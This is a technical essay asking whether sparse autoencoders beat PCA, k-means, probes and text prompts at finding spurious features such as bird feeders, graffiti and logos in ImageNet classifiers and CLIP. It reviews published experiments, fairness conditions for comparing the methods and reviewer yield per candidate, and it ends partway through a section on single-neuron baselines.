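# Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods at finding spurious image features?

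## Spurious image features and the methods compared

A spurious feature is a property of an image that tends to occur with a class in the data but does not define it. A model may come to rely on such a feature. One example comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test image classifiers. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) found a bird feeder in 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird training images and part of a feeder in another 15%. They then collected web photographs that showed a feeder but no hummingbird, and four different ImageNet classifiers labelled these "hummingbird".

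Test accuracy may not reveal a fault like this, because feeders appear with hummingbirds in the test images too. Someone has to think of checking for feeders or use a method that finds them. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that split a model's internal representation of an image into a long list of separate parts, are one candidate. Older methods need less computation, and Neuhaus and colleagues found the feeder with a version of one, principal component analysis (PCA). The question is whether SAEs do any better.

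### Common, represented, relied on

Three separate things can be true of the feeder, and each needs its own evidence. The feeder can be common in the training images. The image encoder, the network that turns an image into a vector (its embedding), can represent the feeder, meaning that a simple formula applied to the vector separates feeder images from the rest. The classifier on top of the encoder can rely on the feeder, meaning that the classifier's answer changes when the feeder is added or removed.

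Neuhaus and colleagues call a feature "correlated" when it often occurs with the class but also occurs without it, "spurious" once the classifier has learned it, and "harmful" if the feature alone is enough to make the classifier predict the class. Many researchers use "spurious" more loosely, for the correlation itself. The looser usage suits an audit better, since an auditor who has just noticed the feeders doesn't yet know how they affect the classifier.

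Experiments on the Waterbirds dataset show that a network can learn the right feature and still rely on a spurious one. The dataset's makers pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto water and land backgrounds, so that the background matches the bird about 95% of the time. The two matching groups have 3,498 and 1,057 training images, and the two mismatched groups have 184 and 56. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the model handles worst. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a standard network on data of this kind and got a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When they tested the same network on the same kinds of birds against plain grey, the figure was 93.7%. When the training data had no mismatched images,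 worst-group accuracy was 38.4% with the backgrounds and 94% on grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

*Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that networks keep spurious features in their representations even after they have learned the proper feature. Finding water in an embedding is therefore weak evidence that a classifier uses it.

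Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested whether a vision transformer that counts objects relies on the information that probes can read from it. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that try to predict a property from a network's internal vectors. They also copied internal vectors from one image's run into another's to see whether the predicted count changed. In the middle layers, probes could read the count from the network's summary vector with over 90% accuracy, but swapping that vector did not change the prediction. Swapping the vectors for individual objects in those same layers did change it, although probes recovered little about the count from them. A successful probe therefore doesn't prove that a model relies on the property. The study tested only one model, fine-tuned on 750 synthetic images of black squares and rectangles, so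 it doesn't show how large the mismatch is in an encoder like CLIP.

SAEs, like other methods, can find a feature without showing that it matters to the model's output. *From What to How* (2025) reports SAE components in CLIP for image captions, watermarks and car logos. It uses the strength of a component's activation as a proxy for its relevance, but acknowledges that activation alone does not always indicate importance for a particular output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) makes the same point about language models. An SAE can reconstruct its input well and have features that people find easy to interpret, yet still be of little use for explaining or controlling behaviour.

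### CLIP and the shared encoder

Much of this work concerns CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has two networks, an image encoder $f_V$ and a text encoder $f_T$. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million image-text pairs from the web, pulling the vectors of matching pairs together and pushing those of mismatched pairs apart. In the notation of *Beyond Native Success* (2026), a study of backdoors in CLIP, the score for an image $x$ and a text $t$ is

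$$s(x,t) = \gamma\,\frac{f_V(x)^{\top} f_T(t)}{\lVert f_V(x)\rVert_2\,\lVert f_T(t)\rVert_2}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and $\gamma$ is a learned scale. To classify a photograph without further training, a user writes a prompt such as "a photo of a hummingbird" for each class and picks the class whose prompt scores highest.

Many developers ignore the text side and train their own classifier on $f_V(x)$, which can spread CLIP's flaws to new systems. If CLIP gives two photographs similar vectors because both contain the same logo, every classifier built on CLIP starts from those similar vectors, whatever its task. The robot systems EmbCLIP, TidyBot and CLIPort all build on CLIP, and *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of attacks on household robots, describes how words visible in a scene can compete with the visual evidence in determining the final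 score. Even a model trained from scratch may not be independent of OpenAI's CLIP. OpenCLIP models learned from LAION-2B, a public set of two billion image-text pairs that its makers filtered with OpenAI's CLIP, according to *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023).

### The Clever Hans study

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) measured the harm this inheritance can do. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its owner, and the phrase now covers any model that is right for the wrong reasons. To look for such cases, the team used BiLRP, which splits the similarity of two images' embeddings into contributions from pairs of patches, one from each image. If two X-rays have similar embeddings because both carry a printed annotation, the largest contributions come from pairs of patches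 that contain the annotations.

Their medical test used PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology images. They merged chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all COVID-negative, with a GitHub collection of 342 positive and 193 negative images, and trained a linear classifier on the embeddings. The classifier reached 88.6% accuracy on a test set of 70 positives and 70 negatives. It classified all 45 NIH images correctly, but its accuracy on the GitHub images was 75.2%, and it flagged 10 of the 25 COVID-negative GitHub scans (40%) as COVID. With so few scans, the 40% rate is imprecise, but the difference from the NIH result is harder to attribute to chance. BiLRP traced the similarity between COVID-positive scans to text-like annotations. BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an account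 from the researchers' institute in Berlin, attributes this text sensitivity to the original CLIP.

The second test is cleaner because the researchers added the artifact themselves. In a BiLRP analysis, a text logo in the corner had contributed to CLIP's similarity score for two garbage truck photographs. The researchers trained classifiers for eight kinds of truck on several encoders, then inserted a similar logo into all 400 test images.

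| Encoder under the classifier | Accuracy, original trucks | Accuracy, logo on every truck |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Supervised network | 83.8% | 83.2% |

Trucks misclassified as garbage trucks made up 55.1% of CLIP's errors, compared with less than 15% for the other encoders. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn from images without captions, and all four classifiers used the same truck photographs. This suggests that the problem comes from CLIP's training on text more than from anything peculiar in the truck data.

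A third test, on 16 kinds of fish, gave less clear results. People often hold the fish in these photographs. When Kauffmann and colleagues kept only images with people and rebalanced the classes, Barlow Twins fell from 83.1% to 75.6% and SimCLR from 82.2% to 78.6%. But SimCLR did no better on images without people (78.4%), and CLIP did slightly worse on them than on images with people. Only Barlow Twins, which scored 81.1% on images without people, clearly did worse when a person was in the picture.

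The team also tried to repair the model by deleting the five feature maps in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text, which raised accuracy on the logo images to 85.0%. When they deleted twenty, accuracy dropped to 81.2% with or without the logo. They used neither an SAE nor PCA for any of this, so the study doesn't rank those methods, but it does provide known faults to test them on.

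### What each method takes in and gives back

All the methods start from embeddings. They differ in what else they need.

| Method | Needs, besides embeddings | Gives back | Must someone name the feature first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Dictionary size and sparsity level | Thousands of latents, each with a direction and an activation for every image | No |
| PCA | Number of directions to keep | Orthogonal directions in order of variance, and each image's position along them | No |
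| K-means | Number of clusters, k | k cluster centres, and one cluster for each image | No |
| Supervised probe | Labels for which images contain the feature | One direction, and a score for every image | Yes |
| Text direction | A prompt, and a text encoder that shares the embedding space | One direction, and a score for every image | Yes |

The usual SAE recipe comes from work on language models. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write it like this, for an input vector $x$ with $d$ entries and a dictionary of $n$ latents:

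$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

The first equation is the SAE's own small encoder. It turns $x$ into $n$ activations, and the ReLU function sets the negative ones to zero. The second equation, the decoder, rebuilds $x$ as a weighted sum of the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$. Each column is the direction of one latent. Normally $n$ is much larger than $d$, on the theory that networks pack more features into a vector than it has dimensions. Training minimizes

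$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on total activation, which drives most entries of $z$ to zero. The penalty also shrinks the activations that should stay large, and it requires tuning $\lambda$. The TopK variant avoids both problems by keeping the $k$ largest activations and setting the rest to zero, which leaves only the reconstruction term in the loss. That idea goes back to *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013).

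Some latents die during training, meaning they stop activating and never recover. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. With countermeasures, 7% were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) applies one of the same countermeasures to SAEs on CLIP, an extra loss term that trains the dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones.

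In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to CLIP. They trained an SAE on embeddings of a large set of unlabelled web images, then named each latent with whichever of 20,000 common English words had the text embedding closest to the latent's direction. They note that sparsity does not guarantee that a latent matches anything a person would recognise, although in their experiments the latents often did.

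PCA and k-means are closer relatives of the SAE than they look. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that all three solve one problem under different constraints. Stack the embeddings as the rows of a matrix $A$, and look for matrices $U$ and $V$ that minimize

$$\lVert A - UV^{\top}\rVert_F^2$$

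The columns of $V$ are the dictionary, and each row of $U$ records how much of each dictionary entry one image uses. K-means allows a single 1 in each row of $U$ and zeros elsewhere. PCA requires the columns of $V$ to be orthogonal. An SAE computes $U$ with a network and allows only a few nonzero entries per row. (Non-negative matrix factorization, a further relative, forbids negative numbers in either matrix.)

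K-means assigns each image to a single cluster, so it cannot record a hummingbird and a feeder as two parts of the same photograph, though it may still put the feeder photographs in a cluster of their own. PCA finds directions along which the embeddings vary, and a feature that appears in every image of a class adds no variation within that class. PCA also cannot return more directions than the embedding has dimensions, whereas an SAE can.

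A supervised probe is typically a linear classifier trained on embeddings with and without the feature. Like the model being audited, the probe can rely on spurious correlations. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that probes for a concept often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on things that merely co-occur with it, so a probe trained to find feeders might be detecting gardens. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions on the network must then confirm.

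Using a text direction takes the least work of these methods. The auditor embeds "a bird feeder" with $f_T$ and ranks images by their cosine similarity to it. This requires no labelled images, but the auditor must be able to name the feature, and the image encoder must have been trained jointly with a text encoder. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn from images alone and have no text encoder. The same is true of DINO, another widely used encoder.

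### Discovery, detection and removal

Discovery means finding a feature that nobody named in advance. Detection means determining which images contain a named feature, or whether an encoder represents it. Removal means getting a classifier to stop relying on the feature.

Neuhaus and colleagues treated finding spurious features, testing the network's reliance on them, and removing their influence as separate steps. To find them, they ran PCA on the network's features separately for each class and showed a person ten components per class, each with its five most strongly activating training images and a synthetic picture that exaggerated the component. The person marked the components that showed something other than the class object. They then used the feeder-only photographs from the web to test whether the network relied on the feeder. To remove a marked component's influence, they subtracted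 its positive contribution from the class score, without retraining.

Most studies do only part of this, and success on one task is easily mistaken for success on another. Kirichenko and colleagues greatly raised worst-group accuracy by retraining the last layer on a small set of images in which the groups were balanced. Their method is impressive at removing spurious features, but it doesn't discover them, because someone must already know that backgrounds are the problem to assemble the balanced set.

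SAE evaluations have a subtler version of the problem. Gao and colleagues scored their SAEs on 61 labelled tasks by searching, for each task, for the single latent that best predicted the labels. A good score means that the dictionary contains the feature, but not that a person browsing millions of latents without labels would find it. Kauffmann and colleagues make the same distinction in their own work. A plot of embeddings with the logo images in a different colour can confirm that the logo matters to CLIP, but only someone who already knows about the logo can colour the plot that way.

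### Conditions for a fair comparison

A comparison between an SAE and a simpler method is fair if both use the same encoder, are fitted on the same data, give the same number of candidates to inspect, and use labels in the same way. Two published results rarely meet all four conditions unless they were designed to be compared.

The truck experiment shows why SAEs and PCA should be compared on the same encoder. The logo is prominent in CLIP's embeddings but barely present in SimCLR's, so if an SAE finds it in CLIP and PCA misses it in SimCLR, the difference could be due to the encoder rather than the method. Neuhaus and colleagues ran PCA on an ImageNet classifier trained to resist adversarial perturbations, while Rao and colleagues fitted their SAE to CLIP, so comparing their results can't show which method is better.

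The data a method is fitted to can matter as much. Feeders are a large source of variation among hummingbird photographs, so PCA fitted only to those photographs is likely to give feeders a direction near the top of its list. If PCA were fitted to all of ImageNet, feeders would probably rank much lower. SAE researchers also have to choose which data to use. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) uses an SAE fitted to everyday photographs for one experiment and fits a new one to skin-lesion images for another.

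The methods differ most in how many candidates they produce. The person who screened ImageNet for Neuhaus and colleagues needed about 45 seconds to check a class's ten components, or roughly 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. The SAEs in *Contrastive Semantic Projection* have 30,000 latents, except for a ready-made one with 49,152. At the same pace, checking 30,000 latents would take about 37 hours. That could be acceptable for an audit of a whole encoder, but it is a lot for someone who only wants to check one class, such as hummingbirds. In practice people shortlist latents, and the shortlisting rule becomes part of the method. *From What to How*, for instance, keeps latents that activate strongly and match no ImageNet class name well.

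A comparison can also mislead if it matches the methods on the wrong quantity. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) keeps 16 components in its PCA baseline because the SAE has 16 active latents per image. But the SAE selects its 16 from a much larger dictionary for each image, while PCA uses the same 16 for every image. This choice may be sensible for fine-tuning, but in a test of discovery it would give the SAE far more chances to find a spurious feature.

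Labels are the hardest condition to check, because a study can use them without saying so. Class labels ("hummingbird") are usually available, and the class-by-class PCA depends on them, but a label-free audit has to do without labels for the spurious feature itself ("feeder"). A study can fit its SAE without labels and then use feature labels to pick the best latent or choose the dictionary size. Kirichenko and colleagues noticed something similar in research on robust training, where several methods infer the groups instead of requiring group labels, but all of them still tuned their settings on a validation set with plenty of minority-group images.

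## The case for sparse autoencoders

Proponents of SAEs argue that there may be more features worth representing than an embedding has entries, and that a network can fit them in by letting their directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. If CLIP's embeddings work this way, no set of perpendicular directions can include every feature, but a larger dictionary of overlapping directions might.

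### More features than dimensions

The argument comes from small artificial networks. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained networks to squeeze a list $f$ of $M$ feature values into $N$ numbers and then recover the list:

$$x = Wf, \qquad f' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}x + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature. An $N$-dimensional space has at most $N$ mutually perpendicular directions, so when $M$ exceeds $N$ some columns overlap, and reading one feature picks up traces of others. If few features are active at once, this interference is usually small and the ReLU can remove much of it. The trained networks represented more features than they had dimensions, in arrangements that included triangles and pentagons.

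In the triangle, three features are arrows of length 1 in a plane, each 120 degrees from the others, and $b$ is zero. If only the first feature is active, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, and the ReLU turns the negative ones into zeros, so the network recovers the list perfectly. If the first two are active, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so the network finds the right features but at half strength. If all three are active, they cancel out and the network recovers nothing. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) measures features per dimension by dividing the sum of the squared entries of $W$ by $N$, which gives 1.5 for this triangle.

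PCA does badly here. If the three features appear one at a time and equally often, the data vary by the same amount in every direction, so PCA has no preferred axes, and any two perpendicular axes can match at most one of the features. An SAE with three latents can match all three. K-means with three clusters can too, because there can also be more clusters than dimensions, but only if the features appear one at a time.

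It is less clear that real image encoders store features in superposition. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that a feature stored this way is useful only to the extent that its value can be read back despite the interference.

The designer chooses the size of an SAE's dictionary, so a large dictionary doesn't by itself show that the SAE has found many concepts. The image encoder CLIP ViT-L/14 produces embeddings with 768 entries, and a public model card, *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders (MSAE) for CLIP*, describes a dictionary of 6,144 latents for them. The paper behind it, *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, reports extracting a little over 120 semantic concepts from CLIP. Most of the 6,144 latents may help reconstruct the embeddings without matching anything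 a person could name.

There is better evidence that latents are easier to interpret than a network's own neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) found that the latents of SAEs trained on models such as CLIP come much closer than the models' neurons to responding to a single concept each. Rao and colleagues asked 22 people to judge whether the top images for each of 15 latents and 9 CLIP neurons had something in common. The latents scored higher, although those whose directions matched no English word well did poorly. But neurons are a weak baseline, and an auditor choosing between methods wants to know how latents compare with principal components or clusters, which this survey did not include.

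Superposition also matters less for some spurious features than for others. Neuhaus and colleagues found the bird feeders by running PCA on one class at a time, so detecting them evidently didn't require an overcomplete dictionary. The argument from superposition is more relevant to features that are rare or account for little of the variation within a class.

### What an auditor would gain

The main practical advantage of SAEs is that users don't have to list possible spurious features in advance. Rao and colleagues tested this on a version of Waterbirds in which every training image has the matching background. They trained a bird classifier on the latents of an SAE fitted to web photographs, keeping only the five latents with the largest weights for each class. The waterbird latents were automatically named "gull", "ducks", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing", and the landbird latents included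 "forest". When the researchers kept only the latents about birds, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 71.3% on waterbirds over land and from 71.3% to 86.6% on landbirds over water.

The backgrounds were an easy target because they are large and always matched the label in training. A person also had to sort the ten latents into birds and other things, though that takes a minute. A more serious limitation is that the audited classifier was itself built from SAE latents. As *From What to How* points out, explaining such a classifier no longer explains the original CLIP model.

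An auditor who notices a "beach" latent can also sort the whole dataset by its activation to see which classes rank highest, though PCA allows the same kind of sorting.

Some SAEs can show where in the image a feature is. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and computes a vector for each, and an SAE trained on those vectors gives each patch its own activations. These would help an auditor tell a latent for rails from one for freight cars, when the two nearly always appear together. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses such an SAE, with 8,192 latents for patch vectors of 768 entries. *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders* offers ready-made SAEs for a CLIP model, each trained on all 257 vectors per image from 4.5 million images.

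The drawback is that an image no longer has a short description. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports latents for land and water backgrounds and for text in images, found in SAEs trained on all patches. One of these SAEs has about 57 active latents per patch, or more than 2,800 activations per image. Simpler methods such as PCA and k-means can also run on patch vectors.

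Finally, one SAE can serve many datasets. Rao and colleagues trained classifiers for four datasets on latents from a single SAE. With a CLIP ResNet-50 encoder, accuracy on ImageNet was 72.9%, compared with 73.3% for a classifier trained directly on the embeddings. On Places365, a dataset of scenes, the figures were 53.5% and 53.4%. The largest drop was on CIFAR100, from 70.3% to 67.5%. Choosing a separate SAE for each dataset improved these results only slightly.

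Reuse has limits, though. The web photographs produced few fine-grained latents, such as ones for parts of a bird. Rao and colleagues also warn that CLIP's own spurious correlations probably carry over into the latents, as with a latent named "plane" that is active for an airport terminal. An auditor who trusted the name could conclude that a classifier was responding to aircraft when it was responding to the building.

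### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) make a narrower case for SAEs in *Position*, which is mainly about language models. They accept that simple baselines have beaten SAEs at detecting a specified concept in text and at steering a model towards one. They also count an attempt to make a model forget specified knowledge as a negative result. In all of these tasks, the researcher chooses the concept in advance. *Position* argues that SAEs are especially useful when the researcher wants to discover concepts instead.

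A concept is "unknown" here if the researcher can't say in advance that it is the answer to the question, even if the concept is familiar and the model already represents it. For example, a researcher may know what a bird feeder is but not that feeders affect a classifier's predictions about hummingbirds.

Peng and colleagues give two reasons why results on one task might not carry over to the other. The first is that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original vector, so someone who has labels for a concept will usually do better to train a classifier on the original. Someone who doesn't know which concept to label can't do that, and for them an SAE's list of candidate concepts is worth some loss of information.

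The second reason is that an unreliable latent can still be useful for discovery. A "feeder" latent that misses half of the feeders is a poor detector, but it can prompt an auditor to check feeders. The auditor can then label photographs directly, without using the latent. Mistakes at the discovery stage waste time, but a later test can catch them.

Their main positive example comes from earlier work led by Movva. The researchers trained an SAE on embeddings of texts such as news headlines, selected latents that predicted an outcome such as reader engagement, and had a language model describe them. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, using topic models or word sequences, or selecting entries of the embedding directly. Raters also found the hypotheses more helpful. The same method would suit images, with a classifier's errors as the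 outcome.

The distinction is good, and it means a failed probing experiment can't rule out SAEs for discovery. But it favors SAEs only over methods that need a named concept, and PCA and k-means don't need one. Peng and colleagues don't list PCA among the baselines for their headline experiments. Topic models, which group texts by theme, are the closest baseline to clustering. So the paper gives a reason to run the comparison on images, and some grounds for optimism about the result, but it can't replace that comparison.

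### Hundreds of failure cases in CLIP

*From What to How*, by Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, is a much more ambitious demonstration than the one on Waterbirds, because it audits CLIP's own scores. The team trained SAEs with 30,000 latents on ImageNet embeddings, allowing 64 active latents per image. They then estimated how much each latent contributes to the similarity score $y$ between an image and a class name. The contribution of latent $j$ is the amount by which the score falls when its activation $a_j$ is set to zero, which a gradient approximates:

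$$R_j = y - y\big|_{a_j=0} \approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

To test the approximation, they switched off latents one by one on 5,000 ImageNet images, starting with the largest $R_j$. The score fell faster than when they started with the most active latents, or with those whose directions were most similar to the class name. In the two largest models, some highly active latents contributed nothing to the score or lowered it. This is good evidence for measuring how much latents contribute to the score instead of how active they are.

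The search for faults used CLIP ViT-B/16 and every fifth ImageNet training image. For each class, the team computed the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of each latent's contribution across the class's own photographs. They then took photographs of other things that still scored highly for the class name, and flagged a latent if

$$z = \frac{R_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j} > 3$$

and it was active on at least ten of them. A construction crane, for example, may score highly for "crane" when the class is the bird. Latents for machinery then contribute far more than they do in photographs of birds, and the filter picks them up.

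People reviewed the flagged latents and sorted the failures into four kinds: words with several meanings, compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", text visible in the image, and spurious correlations. The team then tested how well several CLIP models, from ViT-B/32 up to ViT-H/14, could separate true members of a class from the misleading images. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a true member scores higher than a misleading image. They also checked whether prompt templates and longer class descriptions helped.

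| Kind of failure | Cases | Change in AUROC with fuller prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Words with several meanings | 76 | +0.151 ± 0.028 |
| Compound nouns | 78 | +0.055 ± 0.021 |
| Text in the image | 21 | +0.117 ± 0.033 |
| Spurious correlations | 57 | −0.005 ± 0.012 |

Two thirds of the 232 cases are in the first two rows, and they have more to do with ambiguous class names than with spurious image features. A better prompt often helps with those cases but does nothing for the spurious correlations, as expected if the problem lies in the image. Larger models did better overall. CLIP with text prompts also resisted the spurious correlations better than linear classifiers trained on its embeddings, so an auditor who tests CLIP only with text prompts could underestimate the risk to systems built on the encoder.

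The test set included 50 spurious features that Neuhaus and colleagues had already found in ImageNet with PCA, and it is unclear from the paper whether the 57 features include them. If so, the SAE search added only seven new ones.

The team's medical example is more convincing, because it finds a spurious feature and then reduces its effect. They trained a linear classifier to recognise melanoma from the embeddings of WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for skin images. Two of the most influential latents responded to a red or pink hue in the background. When the researchers made the images redder, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. They then used one of the latents to pick out images with strong and weak red tones, and took the average difference between their embeddings as a "red" direction. After they retrained the classifier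 with random shifts along this direction, making the images redder lowered accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 percentage points, compared with 20.6 before.

No one had to label images for redness. The colour change applied to the whole image, including the lesion, so the test shows that the classifier relied on redness, but not that it relied on the background in particular. There is also no PCA run for comparison, and PCA might easily find an overall colour cast.

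### Yield per candidate

The study compared SAEs with PCA on one measure, the number of distinct labels given to each method's components. The SAE's latents had 5,363 distinct labels and the PCA components had fewer than 500, but much of this gap follows from the size of the dictionaries. At the layer used, ViT-L/14 has vectors of 1,024 entries, which limits PCA to 1,024 directions, while 17,455 of the SAE's latents were active often enough to analyse. The SAE therefore had about 31 distinct labels per hundred latents, and PCA could have had as many as 49 per hundred directions if it kept all of them. Most of the latents also had top images that looked less alike than the researchers expected.

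The time people spend reviewing candidate features is a bigger constraint than computing time, since training each SAE took only 3 to 16 hours on data-centre GPUs. SAEs beat simpler methods only if an auditor who inspects, for example, 200 latents finds more true spurious features than one who inspects 200 principal components or clusters. Five latents for water should count as one feature, and a feature should count only if the classifier relies on it. *From What to How* gives the number of failure cases but not the number of flagged latents that people reviewed to find them, so readers can't calculate how many failure cases it found per latent reviewed.

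The missing comparison would be fairly easy to run. The formula for $R_j$ works for any method that writes an embedding as a weighted sum of directions, including PCA. The same filter could flag principal components for the same people to review.

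## The case for simpler methods

Simpler methods already do much of what SAEs are meant to do. PCA needs only one matrix decomposition, with no training run, and repeating it on the same embeddings gives the same directions, except that signs may flip. An SAE starts from random weights, so two runs can produce different dictionaries. PCA also ranks its directions by variance, so an auditor can start at the top and stop when time runs out. Going on from the tenth direction to the twentieth doesn't change the first ten. A larger SAE dictionary requires a new training run, and a latent from the smaller dictionary may split in two.

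Auditors often have a specific worry. A hospital that wants to know whether its X-ray classifier responds to printed annotations can find out without 30,000 latents. Its staff can label some scans and train a probe or, if the model has a text encoder, write a prompt. Both methods start from the staff's own question, whereas an SAE user must first find the right latent and then check that it represents what it appears to.

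On this view, an SAE should be judged only by what it adds to simpler methods. If PCA finds nine spurious features and an SAE finds the same nine plus one more, the SAE has added one feature, and finding it required training a second network and reviewing its latents. This standard is demanding but justified, because simple methods had found hundreds of spurious features in ImageNet at least a year before Rao and colleagues fitted their SAE to CLIP.

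### How PCA found graffiti on freight cars

Neuhaus and colleagues started from a trained classifier. Its second-to-last layer turns an image $x$ into 2,048 numbers, $\phi(x)$, and its last layer scores class $k$ using a weight vector $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$. They multiplied features and weights entry by entry:

$$\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot \phi(x)$$

Each entry of $\psi_k(x)$ is one neuron's contribution to the score for class $k$. PCA finds the directions of greatest variance, so on the raw features it might return something that the classifier doesn't use. The weighting makes this less likely by shrinking features that have little effect on the class score.

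They then ran PCA on $\psi_k$ over the training images of that class alone. If $\bar\psi_k$ is the class average and $v_l$ is the $l$-th direction, component $l$ contributes

$$\alpha_l(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_{lj}\Big)\; v_l^{\top}\big(\psi_k(x)-\bar\psi_k\big)$$

to the score. The second factor is the image's position along the direction. The first is the sum of the direction's entries, and it converts that position into points. The contributions of all the components, plus a constant, add up to exactly the class score. An SAE gives no such guarantee, since it leaves part of the embedding unreconstructed.

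With 2,048 components for each of 1,000 classes, there were too many to inspect by hand. For each class, the team kept the 128 components with the highest variance and, for each one, altered a plain grey image until it strongly activated the component. They then showed a person the ten components whose altered images the classifier most confidently assigned to the class. The person marked a component as spurious if the altered image showed mainly something other than the class object, the top five training photographs consistently showed the same thing, and heatmaps showed most of the activation outside the object. This produced 337 components, of which 322, spread over 233 classes, remained after a second person checked them.

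That is about 3 spurious features per 100 components shown, or one for every two and a half minutes of the first person's time. This rate gives SAE studies a baseline to improve on.

For freight cars, the suspect feature was graffiti. To test it, the team ranked the nine million photographs in OpenImages, a public collection, by how strongly each activated the graffiti component. Of the top 625 that the original classifier labelled "freight car", 179 both contained no freight car and received the same label from three other classifiers. Graffiti alone was therefore enough to produce the label in four different networks, which is much stronger evidence than a heatmap.

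The same procedure gave 77 photographs for hummingbirds, but many showed red flowers instead of feeders. Parts of a hummingbird feeder imitate flowers, and the component seems to respond to both. A good SAE might give feeders and flowers separate latents, though an auditor would have found the problem either way.

Graffiti makes the classifier label things "freight car" that aren't freight cars. Other features make classifiers confuse two classes. For example, jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats in the training data, so classifiers label many fountains "fireboat".

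### From one classifier to others

The team turned 100 of the features into a test set, Spurious ImageNet, which has 75 photographs per feature showing that feature without the class object. They scored each model by AUC, the same measure as AUROC, with these photographs as the misleading images. A model that ignored the spurious features should score close to 1. They also tested their method SpuFix, which subtracts a spurious component's positive contribution. To use it on another network, they looked for the direction in that network's features that varied most closely with the original component.

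| Classifier | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC | Mean AUC with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 (used for the search) | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L, trained on ImageNet only | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L, first trained on the larger ImageNet-21k | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 with an ImageNet classifier | 88.2% | 0.912 | 0.914 |

More training data helped but didn't remove the problem. Even models trained on ImageNet-21k still had difficulty with flagpoles (with US flags) and bookshops (with storefronts). SpuFix made a large difference to the network in which the team had found the features, but usually a small one to other networks. The exact scores need some care because each photograph had to fool at least two of four chosen classifiers to enter the set. This makes those four, and perhaps closely related models, look worse than they would on a random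 sample of graffiti photographs.

Spurious ImageNet then became a resource for SAE research, as the source of the 50 PCA-found features in *From What to How*.

### What class-wise PCA leaves out

Proponents of SAEs can fairly reply that an SAE can start from unlabelled images, while this procedure needs a classifier and a label for every training image. CLIP comes with neither. An auditor could make up for the missing classifier by using the embedding of a class prompt in place of $w_k$, since CLIP's score is also a sum of products, but would still need a list of classes and some way to sort images into them.

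Ten directions per class is also a short list. A spurious feature outside the top 128 by variance never reaches a human, and neither does one that affects the score without being able to trigger the class alone. The altered images add another restriction, because they make sense only if the network resists adversarial perturbations. The robust network that the team used gets only 57.4% of ImageNet right. Its spurious features turned up in better models too, but the search couldn't have found a feature that only a better model had learned. (The top training photographs would still be available for an ordinary network, and Neuhaus and colleagues say that in principle they are enough to spot a spurious feature.)

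The need for human inspection is a weaker objection, because the SAE audit of CLIP also needed people to review what it flagged, and thirteen hours is not long for all of ImageNet.

### Single neurons as a baseline

Skipping the decomposition and looking at the network's own neurons takes even less computation. Singla and Feizi (2021) did this in *Salient ImageNet* with a robust ResNet-50, a year before the PCA study. They computed the same product of features and weights, averaged it over the images the network assigned to a class, and took the five neurons with the highest averages. They didn't select neurons by their link to the network's mistakes, because a network can classify every image correctly by using a spurious feature.

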